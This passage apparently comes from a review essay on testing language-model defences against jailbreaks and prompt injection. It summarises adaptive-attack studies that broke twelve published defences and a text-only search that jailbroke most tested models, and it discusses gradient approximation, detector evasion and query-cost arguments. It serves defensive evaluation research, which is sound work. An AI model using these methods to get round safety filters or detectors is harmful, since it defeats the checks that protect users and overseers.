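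Kim and colleagues argue that methods which can't enforce a ban on one word are unlikely to enforce a complicated idea of harm. This is plausible but not certain. A single word is easy to define but may be harder to suppress than bomb-making instructions, because a prompt can get a model to copy the word or spell it out without any sign that something is wrong. Meta also put far more work into Llama-2-Chat's refusals than Kim and colleagues put into theirs.

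### Twelve defences and stronger attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2020 exercise on language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, attacked twelve published defences, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work and giving it plenty of computation. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

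Most of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while working for a user.

| Defence | Threat | Approach | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreaks | Optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Extra training | 100% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Wording around the text | above 95% |
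| StruQ | Prompt injection | Extra training | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | Extra training | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | Separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Hidden test of the input | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Prompt injection | Second run for comparison | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

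Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Against a fixed set of known attacks, MetaSecAlign let through 2%, and Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for the two defences that change the wording. The same defences failed more than 90% of the time against an attacker who could adjust the attacks.

Only two of the twelve defences target jailbreaks, so the study is less informative about models such as Llama-2-Chat than the headline suggests. Those two defences are quite different, however, and both failed almost completely. In the attacks on the detectors, the search also had access to the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might lack.

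Human attackers outperformed the automated attacks in the study. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded on every case in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the participants, since a case counted if any of them solved it. But a developer who had run only the automated search would have thought the defence worked in nearly a third of those cases.

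### Attacks that see only text

Random search needs the model's token probabilities and GCG needs its weights, but many commercial services provide neither. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested a search guided only by the target model's written replies. They used the same 50 AdvBench requests as the random search study and allowed 200 queries for each.

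| Target model | Before the search | After the search | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 40% | 79.3 |

The text-only search did at least as well as a search that used token probabilities wherever Zhang and colleagues could run both. On GPT-4.1 mini, the text-only search reached 98%, compared with 56% for the other.

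These searches began from templates that Andriushchenko and colleagues had already adapted to particular models, so the small query counts don't include that earlier human work. With a random start, the success rate on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 100% to 78% and the average number of queries more than doubled, though starting at random made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-70B. These figures are also less certain than the Llama-2-Chat figures that four judges had checked, because the judges here were two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini.

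Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception, as the attack still failed on 60% of requests after 200 queries each. The reported mean of 79.3 queries must leave out these failures, because the 30 failed searches would alone bring the average to 120. So even the successful searches took about six times as many queries on average as on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Anthropic may have made the newer model harder to jailbreak, or the attack may have suited it badly, as the first attack on R2D2 did. The failure rate alone can't show which explanation is right, but longer searches or a new template would help to decide.

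Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack in this way. Their image tests give this some support, since the success rate on Qwen models rose with size from 5% to 47%. The jailbreak results fit less well, because the newer of the two Claude models was much harder to attack.

### What a failed attack can prove

All these studies rest on the argument that failed attacks, however many, cannot prove a model robust, because a single later success would prove it vulnerable. Athalye and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry between attackers, who need to find only one way in, and defenders, who have to show that there is none.

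Let *A* be the set of all attacks that an attacker could carry out, and *T* the attacks that someone has actually tried. If ASR(a) is the success rate of attack *a*, then

max over T of ASR(a) ≤ max over A of ASR(a)

A test measures the left side, but a claim of robustness is about the right side. Trying more attacks can raise the left side but never lower it. If the judge made no mistakes, a reported success rate of 3% therefore sets a minimum for the right side but no maximum.

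The attacks in *T* can also be stronger together than the best of them is alone. Write s(a, r) = 1 if attack *a* breaks request *r*, and 0 if it doesn't. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each input, which for *N* requests gives

(1/N) · Σ max over a of s(a, r)

If one attack succeeds on half of the requests and another succeeds on the other half, a table would show a 50% success rate for each, even though an attacker who tried both would succeed on every request.

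Failed attacks give some information about a defence, as the known-solution tests showed, but the record of earlier defences suggests that they usually don't give much. Nearly all of the thirteen image defences from 2020 had survived their developers' adaptive tests, so surviving such a test was a poor way to tell a sound defence from a broken one.

A proof would avoid the problem by covering every attack in *A*, including those nobody has thought of. Such proofs exist for some image defences, within strict limits on how much the image may change. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) claims a guarantee for a language model defence, but this doesn't amount to immunity, since a version of PAIR adapted to that defence still had success rates between 2% and 40% in the paper's tests.

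### Rankings, access, filters and cost

HarmBench tested R2D2 and Llama-2-Chat with the same attacks, requests and judge, and which model appeared safer depended on the attack. So fixed attacks, which can't prove robustness, may also fail to show a company which of two models is safer.

| Attack in HarmBench | R2D2 | Llama-2-Chat 13B | Llama-2-Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6% | 30% | 38% |
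| PAIR | 48% | 15% | 15% |
| TAP | 61% | 14% | 13% |

R2D2 looks much safer under GCG than under PAIR and TAP, so a ranking based on varied attacks is better than one based on GCG alone. A model that fails a well-known attack certainly has a problem, but Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that even a large set of fixed attacks can greatly overstate robustness. On JailbreakBench, the wide gap between Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat under older attacks disappeared under their new one.

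A stronger objection is that most people who use a chatbot can't see its weights or probabilities. This hardly matters for Llama-2-Chat, whose weights are public, but matters more for hosted models. The attack that worked on Claude 3 Opus relied on an interface option that Anthropic could withdraw. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that small random changes in the probabilities OpenAI reported made their search less effective.

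The text-only results weaken this objection but do not remove it. Attackers who saw only the models' replies still succeeded on nearly every request to five of six models. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON defeated it 76% of the time, and full knowledge of it added only 19 percentage points. A company can still watch for users who send many similar prompts in a row, a defence Zhang and colleagues suggest. The success rates above do not include the risk that an attacker loses their account partway through a search.

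Some defences did stop attacks that people were using. *SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a defence that randomly alters copies of the prompt before the model answers, and reports that it cut GCG's success rate to below one percent. The paper also tested adaptive attacks, which did no better than attacks made for an undefended model. However, the defence only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

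The failure of those adaptive attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because a stronger attack might still succeed. *SmoothLLM* notes that gradients can't pass through its random changes, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* argues that only gradient-free attacks, such as PAIR, can adapt to this kind of defence. Developers of image defences had relied on the same obstacle, but Athalye and colleagues got around it in 2018 by approximating the gradient.

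Filters on the model's output are more promising in principle, because the attacker has to get the harmful text past them. In the purple problem, a filter that searches for the word "purple" works perfectly, but real harm can't be defined that exactly. When Kim and colleagues used the HarmBench judge as a filter on ordinary reading-comprehension questions, it rejected 64.3% of the answers. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tried, but still recommend detectors as one part of a defence because they need few resources to stop careless attackers.

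A defence is better if it takes longer to break, and adversarial training does seem to make attacks require more computation. In the purple problem, GCG needed 100 steps and a suffix of 20 tokens for the original Llama-IT, but 2,300 steps and 300 tokens after the last round of training. Athalye and colleagues argue, however, that robustness hasn't increased if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on attacks needing too much computation, as encryption does, but not if a group of graphics processors can defeat it in a day.

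This reply is convincing for a model with public weights, where one person can find a suffix and share it with everyone. It is less so for a hosted service that can notice an attack and respond, where the difference between 5 queries and 500 might decide whether the attacker gets caught. But a test measures the effort required by the best attack known at the time, which is only an upper limit on what a future attacker will need. On Llama-2-Chat, the effort fell sharply once someone had written a good template and found a first suffix.

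### Claims with conditions attached

Athalye and colleagues recommend making claims specific enough to test, stating what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and how often the defence then holds. The adversarial training result from 2018 held up partly because it took this form. It gave an accuracy for pixel changes up to a stated size, so an attack outside that limit wouldn't have contradicted it.

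Language models have no natural equivalent of the pixel limit, so a robustness claim has to specify the attack instead. For R2D2, the claim would be that GCG, as Mazeika and colleagues ran it, succeeds on 6% of HarmBench's requests. That is still true after the later attacks, and readers would have known not to expect the same result from a different prompt.

Nasr and colleagues want developers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand before anyone claims it is robust, since they know it best, and then to release it in a form that other people can easily attack. They also recommend that companies give human testers full details of the defences in place. Such testing still can't prove robustness, but it is stronger evidence if skilled testers had those details and failed to break the defence.
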